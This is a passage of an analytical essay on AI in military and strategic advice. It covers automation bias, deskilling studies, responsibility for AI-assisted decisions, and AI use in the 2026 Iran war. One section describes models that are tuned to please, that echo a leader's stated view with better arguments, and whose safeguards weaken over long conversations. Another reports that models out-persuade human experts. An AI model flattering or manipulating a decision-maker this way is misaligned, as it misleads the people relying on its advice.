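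Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists much more than they misled cadets, and several differences may explain why. A mammogram is harder to read than a wing tip, and the cadets had committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. The radiologists had also started with ten correct suggestions, and a good record gives people less reason to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

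These findings don't transfer easily to advice on whether to use force. In the West Point test, the researchers knew whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the cadets had a guide to the three features that distinguished the two. As Goldfarb and Lindsay note, few military problems are so well defined. Whether the navy should escort tankers, for example, has no known correct answer, so researchers can't count how often an adviser followed wrong advice on it. At most, they could plant a flaw in an output and see whether the adviser finds it.

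A single mistake can also do more harm at the strategic level. A targeting cell makes thousands of similar decisions, so its commander can focus on average performance. A chief of defence handles far fewer crises, and misjudging one may lose a war even if the previous nine judgements were right.

Participants in the studies were also told when the advice came from an AI. In a headquarters, the chief may receive a staff paper signed by a colonel without knowing that a model drafted three of its paragraphs. If officers distrust advice because it is labelled "AI", they will lose that caution when the label is missing, but they may still accept writing because it is fluent. The Israeli result would then overstate how carefully senior officers will read AI-written advice. The staff should mark the model's paragraphs. They should also record which of them the colonel has checked, so that the chief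 doesn't discount good work just because a model wrote it.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

It is hard to learn from experience when to trust a tool if the result arrives late and several tools contributed to it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this problem with a naval computer game. The player commanded five aircraft and had to attack an enemy carrier while protecting a friendly one. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack, and another how many to keep for defence. The player made a decision each minute, with 30 seconds to think, and got a final score after at most seven minutes.

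The players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a defeat and tended to blame one of the two AI advisers whether or not it was responsible, so their corrections had little to do with what had gone wrong. The study had only 26 participants, all of whom played video games, and it didn't require any of them to be military officers. But they got a clear score within minutes and then played another game, which is far better feedback than any government gets on its strategy.

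Suppose the escorts begin, and each evening the staff use a model to estimate how likely the coastal state's boats are to harass the next day's convoy. It gives a 20 per cent chance for each of six days. The first five days are quiet. On the sixth, boats surround a tanker, and the admirals say the model is useless.

The staff can work out how far their opinion should move. Say they began by thinking it equally likely that the model was sound, so that harassment really happens on 20 per cent of such days, or too optimistic, so that it happens on 40 per cent. After the six days, the odds that the model is too optimistic are

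$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{5} \times \frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.47$$

to 1, which is a probability of about 32 per cent. They should trust the model more than they did at the start. The five quiet days each counted a little in its favour, and together they outweigh the bad one, though the bad one is all anybody remembers.

The fault may lie with another tool. On the sixth day the convoy sailed with one frigate because the other was still waiting for the fuel berth, and the planning software had allowed twelve hours for that stop. The staff would see this quickly if they had logged each decision as they made it. People who reconstruct their reasons after a failure tend to remember doubting whichever tool is now being blamed. For every output they use, the staff should record the claim they relied on, who accepted it and why, and what would show that it was wrong.

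The staff can't always explain an outcome from the log. If the coastal state seizes a tanker three months later, the cause may be a speech in its parliament that had nothing to do with any tool's output. The staff should then be willing to write "cause unknown" and trust each tool as much as they did before.

### When the model argues well

Most strategic advice gets little useful feedback, so advisers are likely to judge an output partly by how convincing it is. Persuasiveness is becoming a worse guide to an output's quality. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Because the experts in that comparison were doing the persuading, it doesn't show how easily a model could persuade an experienced officer about her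 own field when she has staff who can object.

A polished paper is not much evidence of careful study when a model wrote it. Senior officers have done fairly well by treating a major's closely argued paper as some evidence that he has studied the problem, because writing it took him three days. A model can write an equally polished paper for either side in a minute.

The chief can test how much the writing itself is persuading her. Her staff ask the model, in a new session, for the best case against escorts, at the same length as its case for them. If she finds both convincing, her sense of being convinced is not evidence for either. She shouldn't conclude that the two options are equally good, because a model will also write a readable case for an impossible option, such as sending all nine frigates when some are in dry dock.

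An easier precaution is to have a staff officer rewrite the output as a list of plain statements, each with its source, before the chief reads the original. For the escort plan, the first statement would be that there were 14 encounters and no shots fired, with the navy's own reports as the source. The second would be that the neighbour's port stays open to warships during a conflict, with the source left blank.

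## Taking the advice to the leader: responsibility, dissent and time

Once the staff have checked the escort plan, the chief of defence has to turn it into advice. The prime minister may have ten minutes to read that advice before the cabinet meets. He needs to know what she thinks and which parts of the advice came from software, because he would question a colonel's judgement and a model's output differently.

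### Half a page for the prime minister

The note should open with the chief's own conclusion. It should then say what the AI contributed, where she disagreed with it and why, and what would change her advice. A note on the strait might read like this (the details are invented, as before).

> **Should the navy escort merchant ships through the strait?** Yes, if the neighbouring government agrees to refuel our frigates even after shooting starts, and if you accept that we can protect only eight of the twelve ships that sail each week. Meanwhile, we should offer to put independent pollution inspectors on the ships. The main risk is that the coastal state fires on a convoy. I don't know whether it would, and from the record I can't rule out a chance of nearly one in five each time. It would need about 32 days, give or take 9, to close the strait completely. Software suggested the inspectors and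 worked out the convoy schedule, which an officer checked by hand. We also asked a language model whether to escort the ships, but its answer changed with our wording, so I gave it no weight. I rejected the software's "low" rating for the risk of shooting because it was based on 14 quiet encounters last year, all before the seizures. The software estimated that closing the strait would take 30 days, and I estimated 40. Its estimates have been closer in past exercises, so our figure leans towards 30. The head of the navy advises against escorts because one of our three available frigates has a failing gearbox. He would send the most important cargo overland. I would change my advice if the neighbour refused to refuel our frigates or if we saw any sign of mine-laying. If a local commander seized the tankers without orders, talks may be enough.

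The note ties each AI contribution to the claim it affects, because a line saying "AI assisted in preparing this advice" would give the prime minister nothing specific to ask about. The 40 test runs and the weighting of the two estimates should go in an annex that an official outside the chief's command can read. The chief chose which outputs to report, and an adviser who disliked escorts could leave out the ones that favoured them.

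The note also records the admiral's dissent separately from any disagreement in the model's output. The prime minister can ask the admiral to defend his view. A model that recommends escorts under one wording of the question but not another hasn't reached a view in the same sense. If its output contains a good objection, someone on the staff should check it and put their name to it. The annex preserves any objections that nobody dared to adopt.

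### Who answers for the advice

If the escorts lead to a war, parliament will ask who was responsible. The prime minister decided, the chief advised, an officer accepted the software's timings and a company trained the model. A responsibility gap exists when a machine helps cause harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

Mitja Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, expects such gaps in responsibility in decisions to use force. AI systems are opaque, and they have the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no one's share seems large enough to justify blaming them. The machine can't be blamed either, because it isn't a moral agent. Sienknecht's conference paper *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) calls it ethically unacceptable that a state could use lethal violence with no responsible subject to blame for wrongdoing.

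This argument is strongest where software acts by itself, as when an automated defence returns fire. It is weaker for advice, because the prime minister still decides whether to send the frigates. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 policy report from the Australian National University (ANU), Toni Erskine says that responsibility stays with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies. On this view, advice from an AI system "neither redirects nor dilutes" that responsibility. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a system's autonomy also draws attention away from the people who trained it and set its permissions.

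Naming someone as responsible doesn't make it fair to blame them, though. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A chief who signs whatever the software produces puts herself in that position. Erskine and Miller worry about the opposite problem, in which leaders mistake a fluent model for a responsible agent and feel the decision is no longer quite theirs.

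International law gives the chief a practical reason to keep records. In a brief for Erskine's report, the law professor Ashley Deeks writes that a state has probably broken the law if its AI leads it to use force in error, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or another recognised excuse applies. Deeks calls this area of law nascent, but a government that wants to plead a reasonable mistake will have to show what it checked.

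Sienknecht's remedy is proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of an AI system, that cannot bear it. To make this possible, governments would set up an AI oversight body with members including experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, developers and decision-makers. The body would be part of the military's structure, with strong links to politics and the law, and would advise on decisions to use force.

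Before a crisis, such a body could usefully approve a model for estimating deployment times, forbid its use for predicting whether a government will fight, and require new tests after each update. If one named member signed each approval, parliament could fairly ask that person later whether the tests had been good enough. But the body couldn't answer for the decision to escort the tankers, since it would lack the prime minister's authority and much of the chief's knowledge, and would have only two days to meet. A large committee also worsens the problem of many hands by involving more people. Sienknecht claims only that the body creates the preconditions for holding individuals responsible, which seems right.

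### The people who fit the system in

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue that discussions of responsibility neglect integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an organisation. Integrators may be project managers, interface designers, security specialists or lawyers. They explain to developers what ministers and generals need, and tell those leaders what the system can't do.

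The article imagines a government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model to help with decisions on war. An integrator would first ask whether anyone should use it for this. If the government went ahead, the integrator would investigate where the model came from, tell users about its known faults, log its inputs and outputs, watch for updates and keep a way to shut it down everywhere at once. Commanders and ministers would have to decide on some of the article's other suggestions, such as abort mechanisms on weapons and a policy for compensating a country attacked by mistake.

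To show what happens without integrators, Müller and colleagues describe how senior American officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had saved the wrong number after an automatic suggestion. Müller and colleagues say trained integrators would have caught this. Integrators might have, but the officials should not have been using Signal for this discussion, and people who ignore that may also ignore an integrator.

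The article recognises that powerful users can overrule or dismiss integrators, who may therefore keep quiet. A system for heads of government also has only a handful of users, who change after elections, so ordinary user testing is difficult. Flaws in advice on going to war may also never be discovered, whereas a navy using an insecure code may find out when the enemy acts on its messages.

| Who | A duty this person or body could carry out | A duty beyond their reach |
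|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Set the aim and the acceptable risk, and ask what the advice depends on | Judge how reliable the model is |
| Chief of defence | Reach her own conclusion and give a reason for each output she relied on | Explain how the model produced its answer |
| Oversight body | Approve or forbid each use in advance, and investigate afterwards | Answer for one decision about war |
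| Integrator | Keep the logs, report updates and warn users of faults | Stop a minister who insists on using the model |
| Developer | Disclose known limits and changes | Foresee every use |

The integrator would be in a stronger position if they had the right to put a written objection in the annex and the chief couldn't remove it. A determined minister could still go ahead, but he could no longer say he hadn't been told about the objection.

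### Four departments and one system

Suppose the prime minister asks the defence staff, the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and the treasury whether the coastal state is bluffing. All four say yes. Suppose also that each is right 70 per cent of the time on such questions, and that he began with no idea either way. If the four reached their views separately, the odds that the state is bluffing are

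$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^4 \approx 30$$

to 1, or about 97 per cent. If all four took their answer from the same AI system, he has heard one opinion four times, and the chance is still 70 per cent. If three used the system and one didn't, it is about 84 per cent.

The leader also loses the disagreement that would warn him a question is hard. Four separate departments of this quality would agree unanimously only about a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time he would know to ask more questions. Departments that copy one system always agree, and an adversary who deceives that system deceives the whole cabinet. This can happen without the carelessness or fear of speaking up found in ordinary groupthink, because each official has read a sensible analysis and finds that colleagues seem to have confirmed it independently.

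The Pentagon is moving towards shared systems such as Maven. Sharing data has advantages, since ministers shouldn't spend a meeting arguing over how many frigates are at sea. The departments can still interpret the same data separately. Each paper should name the systems and sources behind its main judgement, so that the cabinet secretary can see when four papers rely on the same ones.

In Erskine's report, Yee-Kuang Heng recommends building a "challenge function" into Australia's net assessment staff to question AI-enabled intelligence analysis routinely and well before a crisis. If the challenge team used the same model as everyone else, it would miss many of the same things, so at least some of its members should work from the original reports. Osonde Osoba recommends regular exercises in which a red team, a group playing the opponent, looks for blind spots that AI has introduced across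 the institution.

### When the prime minister asks a model himself

The prime minister may not wait for the half page. He could ask an off-the-shelf model the night before whether to escort the ships. Müller and colleagues point out that these models are cheap and need no training, so leaders can start using them without telling the officials who are supposed to check them.

This would be partly good. He could ask basic questions he would be embarrassed to ask an admiral, and he would depend less on a chief whose service has its own interests. Leaders have always consulted outsiders, and a meeting is more useful when the prime minister brings a sharp question about, for example, refuelling.

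But the chief now has to argue against an answer she hasn't seen. If the leader told the model that he leaned towards escorts, it may have repeated his opinion with better arguments. Müller and colleagues warn that developers tune these models to please and convince, and that a long conversation can weaken their safeguards. A public model also lacks the secret reports, and typing them in would be worse than leaving them out. Her staff may start shaping their advice around what they guess the model told him.

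Forbidding a leader to use a model would probably just lead him to use it secretly. It is better to give him a version on a secure network and have him routinely bring the question and answer to the briefing, so that the staff can ask the question again without his opinion in it. He may reasonably object that a log of his private doubts could leak or end up before an inquiry, so a government that wants him to use the secure version will have to decide in advance who may read the log.

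### The Australian recommendations

Erskine's report collects 19 briefs by scholars and practitioners from a project that Australia's Department of Defence funded. Apart from the recommendations already described, these are the most relevant to advice to leaders.

| Recommendation | What may get in the way |
|---|---|
| Put senior officers and intelligence specialists at the core of decisions, and prohibit automating the decision to use force | Little, since this is close to what most cabinets do |
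| Teach leaders that AI outputs are data-driven guesses, and don't make systems seem like people | Users soon stop reading warnings on a screen |
| Write contracts that reveal a model's data, training and limits | Suppliers may refuse |
| Redraw chains of command and lines of accountability that AI disrupts | Nobody may notice the disruption until something fails |
| Limit what officials use AI-assisted warning of an attack for | The limit is hardest to keep in a crisis |
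| Test how allies' AI systems interact, both as partners and as opponents | Allies would have to share secret systems |
| Consider an independent regulator, on the model of other hazardous technologies | It would need access to the most secret decisions a state makes |
| Review AI errors openly afterwards | Governments dislike publishing their mistakes |

Most of these arguments rest on theory rather than trials, and many of the report's other proposals ask for more research or education. The briefs also disagree about how much time decisions should take. Neil Renic wants governments to keep some "slack" in their decision-making, because a process without it breaks when conditions change unpredictably. Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient rules for responsible AI slow a state down so much that its threats fail to deter.

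### AI and speed in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is now the main evidence people cite about AI and speed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting intelligence on threats to aircrew in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both statements appear in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving air force officer.

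The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays accounts from the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* that the software suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. People still made the decision to fire, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

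The worst known error was a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab on the first day. Iranian state media reported 165 deaths. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. Media reports citing American officials say that US forces were involved and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed. Old intelligence could have misled a human planner too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can make the same error faster.

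People also disagree about whether the campaign succeeded. Cooper says it met its military objectives in under 40 days. O'Connor writes that nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". AI gets more of the blame in the article's headline than in its text, where former officials say the systems largely did what their programmers intended. The war might have gone no better without AI.

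None of these accounts describes AI advising President Trump on whether to start the war. They concern targeting, where speed has an obvious value because a missile launcher can drive away. In the strait case, the prime minister is mainly waiting for information that no computer has, such as whether the neighbour will let his frigates refuel. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that it will. Escorts are worth 10 units if it agrees and −10 if it refuses, and staying in port is worth 0. The gain from deciding after the neighbour answers is

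$$(0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0) - (0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10) = 4$$

He should wait if the delay does less than 4 units of harm, and faster software changes that calculation only if it brings the answer sooner. Delay also gives people time to think of a better option. If Kennedy's advisers had been forced to finish on their first day in October 1962, they might well have recommended an air strike.

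### The case for deciding faster

Waiting sometimes loses far more than 4 units. If the coastal state is about to mine the strait, an adequate decision on Tuesday may be worth more than a good one on Thursday. Osoba's worry about deterrence is that an adversary who knows a cabinet needs a week to respond may seize what it wants in three days. Fast staff work can also give a leader more time to think. If software cuts the calculations from 20 of the chief's 48 hours to two, the prime minister gains 18 hours.

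Those 18 hours are the best argument for speed, but only for speed in staff work. They help only if somebody protects them, and the cabinet is more likely to meet 18 hours earlier. Erskine and Jenny Davis warn in Erskine's report that organisations may cut the time they allow for checking AI outputs until the checks seem redundant.

For threats that leave only minutes to respond, ministers can do most of their thinking in advance. A captain with clear rules on when to fire can respond at once to a boat that attacks a tanker, and the cabinet can have spent a week on those rules. This also meets much of Osoba's concern, since a quick response deters an adversary however long the ministers argued beforehand. Advance planning fails when nobody foresaw the threat, and the prime minister may then have to act on poor information. Renic's slack is useful in such cases because officers with some spare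 time can deal with the surprise.

Fast responses on both sides are a separate danger. If the coastal state's staff also use AI, each government may answer the other's last move before noticing that it was meant as a concession. Müller and colleagues suggest "action rate limiters", which would slow a state's responses when such a spiral may be starting. A government would hesitate to install one unless it believed its opponent was slowing down too.

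The chief can often gain time without relying on the other side. If she asks the dockyard tonight to work double shifts on the two frigates under repair, the prime minister can take another three days to decide and still have his ships in place by day 20.

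## Keeping the expertise that the arrangement depends on

When the chief of defence rejected the software's "low" rating and asked about the fuel berth, she used skills she had learned before the software existed. As a lieutenant she drew up convoy schedules by hand, and her captain sent most of them back. The lieutenants on her staff now get a schedule in under a minute. One of them may have her job in twenty years and will have to find the faults in kinds of plans he has never made.

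The damage would build up slowly. Officers learn to judge an analysis by doing many of their own and hearing what is wrong with them. Once software does the analysis faster, a busy staff has little reason to keep doing it by hand. Experienced officers can still check the output, so for some years the arrangement works well and nobody sees a need to change it. Then those officers retire, and their successors are less able to check the output. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about such "ironies of automation" decades ago. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the paradox as a loss of human ability caused by machines meant to improve it.

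### Losing a skill and never learning it

The chief might lose a skill she has, while the lieutenant might never acquire it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. That loss is fairly easy to notice because the person used to do better, and in principle practising again restores the skill. If a lieutenant never learned to write an estimate, there is no better earlier work to compare his with, and a refresher course won't help him.

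Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on how well people did with the AI overestimated how well they did afterwards. A promotion board that reads only AI-assisted staff papers could easily overestimate how well an adviser would do without AI.

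### Doctors who worked without AI again

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that points out polyps, and used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

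A comparison of two periods can show that detection fell, but not that the software caused it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The patients' age and sex probably do not explain the fall, because the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after adjustment for both.

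The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have meant about 34 per cent here. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit because the doctors who worked without AI in them had already become worse at finding adenomas. But different patients or hurried work would also have lowered detection with and without the software.

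Even if the software caused the decline, three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less motivated and less focused without it. The cause affects the remedy, because an officer who has stopped concentrating needs different help from one who has forgotten how to do the work.

A Norwegian trial, which began before the Polish results came out, found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used similar software. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

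| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly, but this doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. Chance could also explain the difference, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors should have improved anyway between the first phase and the last, which were about 17 months apart on average. Their rate was flat after adjustment for the mix of patients, which could mean that they learned less than they would have without the software.

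Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity that both studies were trying to get at. In slightly simplified notation, the "skilling effect" at time *t* is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Y_{it}(\text{AI until } t,\ \text{none at } t) - Y_{it}(\text{never AI})\Big]$$

Here *N* is the number of decision-makers and *Y* is person *i*'s result at time *t*. If a higher *Y* is better, a negative λ means that people who lose the AI do worse than if they had never had it. Nobody can be in both situations, so a trial has to assign some people at random to lose the AI and others never to get it, and compare them on the same dates. Neither colonoscopy study had a group that never used the software. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated use.

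### Pilots and the picture in their heads

Airlines have used automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They switched off the automation in stages until the pilots had to work out in their heads where they were and where they should be going. In *Use It or Lose It*, Werfelman (2015) reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as following the aircraft's position without a map display.

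The result is worrying because an adviser's job is closer to keeping that picture than to moving the controls. But a simulator session measures how pilots perform on the day, and without a comparison group who had flown less automated aircraft, it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. The contrast between manual and cognitive skills is also less settled than people often assume. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor skills too. Random selection makes the sample more representative, but the pilots weren't randomly assigned different amounts of practice over the years, so differences between them may have other causes.

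The crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, seem never to have learned to fly by hand at high altitude. People often cite the crash as a case of lost skill, and *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* does too, but the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is the absence of any training in that kind of flying.

### People who are still learning

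Randomised trials on learners give better evidence of cause. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version set up as a tutor to support students' own work largely removed the harm.

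*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in sessions of about 15 minutes. In its better-controlled experiment on fractions, 585 adults solved 11 problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more on their own. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the last three, compared with 77 per cent for the others. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. These two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so the answer-seekers may have cared less. Participants also had no reason to struggle with a hard problem, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

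AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Those who had access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than those without one, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts. But in another trial, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz, and those who delegated the work to the AI seemed to lose most.

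So a lieutenant who asks a model why an estimate is weak may well learn more than one who asks it to write the estimate. These trials can't show how large the difference would be after ten years of staff work. The long-term effect is an open question even for trainee endoscopists, whom researchers can test far more easily. A review of five trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that they detect more adenomas with AI and identified their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

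### Fewer officers, each with more expertise

The smaller staff that War on the Rocks proposes would have more expertise per officer, because most of the cuts would fall on posts that produce information. Some of those posts teach little, because collecting data and assembling briefings takes many hours but no judgement. In others, though, future senior advisers learn to analyse.

"Expertise per officer" can also rise without anybody becoming more expert. Years of experience are a crude measure of expertise, but they can illustrate this. A hypothetical headquarters has ten senior officers with 20 years' experience each and 30 juniors with three years each, an average of 7.25 years. Cutting 20 of the junior posts raises the average to 11.5 years but reduces the total from 290 years to 230.

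The greater harm comes later, when the headquarters has fewer trained officers to promote. If junior posts last three years and senior posts last five, the old headquarters trained ten officers a year and needed two new senior officers, so it could promote the best one in five. The smaller headquarters trains only about three a year and must promote three in five of them. Nobody would notice the effect for perhaps fifteen years, and correcting it would take about as long again.

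Having fewer juniors could improve their training. With equal numbers of seniors and juniors, every junior could have a mentor, and ten well-taught officers may be worth more than thirty who spent their days formatting slides. The armed forces could also train analysts in schools and exercises, much as airlines train pilots in simulators. But that training costs money, and a ministry that cuts posts to save money will be tempted to cut the training as well.

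War on the Rocks also warns of more immediate risks. A small staff may not be able to cope with losing a section chief during a crisis, and a staff that has lost the habit of planning without machines may be unable to plan when the network fails.

### Clausewitz and the "inward eye"

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI threatens a commander's intuition, which Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, or the "inward eye". It is the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Clausewitz thought it partly inborn, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat emphasise that officers develop it through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves.

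They expect AI to interfere in three ways. Commanders who routinely approve an algorithm's recommendations stop practising their own judgement. Officers who use similar systems think more alike, which makes them easier to surprise. And political choices built into the software can reach the commander unnoticed, so nobody is clearly responsible for them.

Clausewitz can explain why practice might matter, but not how AI affects modern officers. On that question, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were wrong. The rate varies far more than this range suggests. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, while inexperienced radiologists misread about 80 per cent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even a high rate wouldn't show that years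 of deferring to AI weaken people's judgement. The studies of doctors and pilots address that question more directly, though they concern skills on which people get fairly quick feedback.

The claim that intuition needs practice is also weak when the task is judging whether a foreign government will fight, because practice without feedback may only make a chief of defence more confident. In that case, she has no reliable intuition to lose by using AI. A better reason to worry is that AI can leave her successors less able to analyse an estimate and identify its assumptions.

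### What a staff could do about it

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without AI at regular intervals | Staff time and slower work | Standard advice in aviation, but none of the studies above tested a schedule |
| Rotate officers between tasks | Less specialised officers and more handovers | Not tested in the studies above |
| Write a judgement before consulting the AI | A few minutes per question | Reduces over-reliance within a session, but lasting skill is unproven |
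| Give learners hints instead of answers | Slower work while they learn | Tested in a school, with good results |
| Use AI as the opponent in exercises | Preparation, and the risk of teaching the wrong lesson | Not tested in the studies above |

**Planning without AI.** The US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual skills, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends the same for surgeons. For a staff of twenty, planning without AI for two days each quarter would take 160 officer-days a year, less than one officer's working year. That would be worthwhile just to find out whether the staff can still plan when the network is down. It is less certain that it would preserve their judgement. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived, and their detection rate still fell.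 If the software caused the fall, working without it now and then isn't enough. Perhaps somebody also has to review the unaided work and tell people what they missed.

An officer who rotates between posts, spending six months on logistics and six on intelligence, can check both kinds of output and take over if a colleague is killed or falls ill. But she gets less practice at each, and rotation won't help if the software does the analysis in every post.

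Having advisers write down their own answer before they consult the AI is the least demanding remedy and has the most experiments behind it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites several in which committing to an answer first, or adding a step for reflection, reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly used single sessions, so it can't show whether people keep their skill for years. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, people who did more of the reasoning themselves while the AI was available gained more skill. The experiment randomly varied the cost of asking for help, but people decided for themselves how hard to think, so effort may not have caused all of the gain.

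Bastani's tutor, which gives hints, is the best-tested remedy for learners. A headquarters could copy it by giving lieutenants a version of the model that criticises their estimates but doesn't write them. However, a lieutenant with a deadline will open a version that writes them, so his superior could ask to see the rough draft.

Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers to train in simulation-supported planning exercises with compulsory time for reflection. An AI opponent would let a lieutenant fight the strait crisis twenty times in a month instead of once a year with a room full of colleagues. However, an officer who trained only against models like those in Payne's wargames, which never chose a concession, might come to expect that real governments won't concede either. An instructor should play some of the opponents and tell the officers afterwards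 which of the model's moves a real government would be unlikely to make.

Officers can practise forecasting without making the advice to the prime minister worse. The duty officer in the strait now passes on the model's forecast of harassment unless she can name a fact it lacked. She can still write her own forecast each evening before she sees the model's, even if nobody uses it. This takes a few minutes, and by the following evening she knows whether she was right. A new lieutenant should write one too, and she should go through his mistakes with him.

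## Measuring whether the team gives better advice

The chief of defence seldom learns whether her advice was right, unlike the duty officer in the strait, who learns each evening whether her last forecast of harassment was correct. If the prime minister sends the escorts and nobody seizes another tanker, the escorts may have deterred the coastal state, or it may never have planned another seizure. After a year of working with AI, the chief's staff will probably feel that their advice has improved, but they could be wrong. Managers who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price also became more confident, and their forecasts got worse.

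### Why real outcomes are a poor score

Governments rarely have to decide whether to go to war, and luck affects each result. Suppose one adviser judges a crisis correctly 70 per cent of the time and another does so 60 per cent of the time. Over ten crises, which may be more than either sees in a career, the weaker adviser will do at least as well as the stronger one about 40 per cent of the time.

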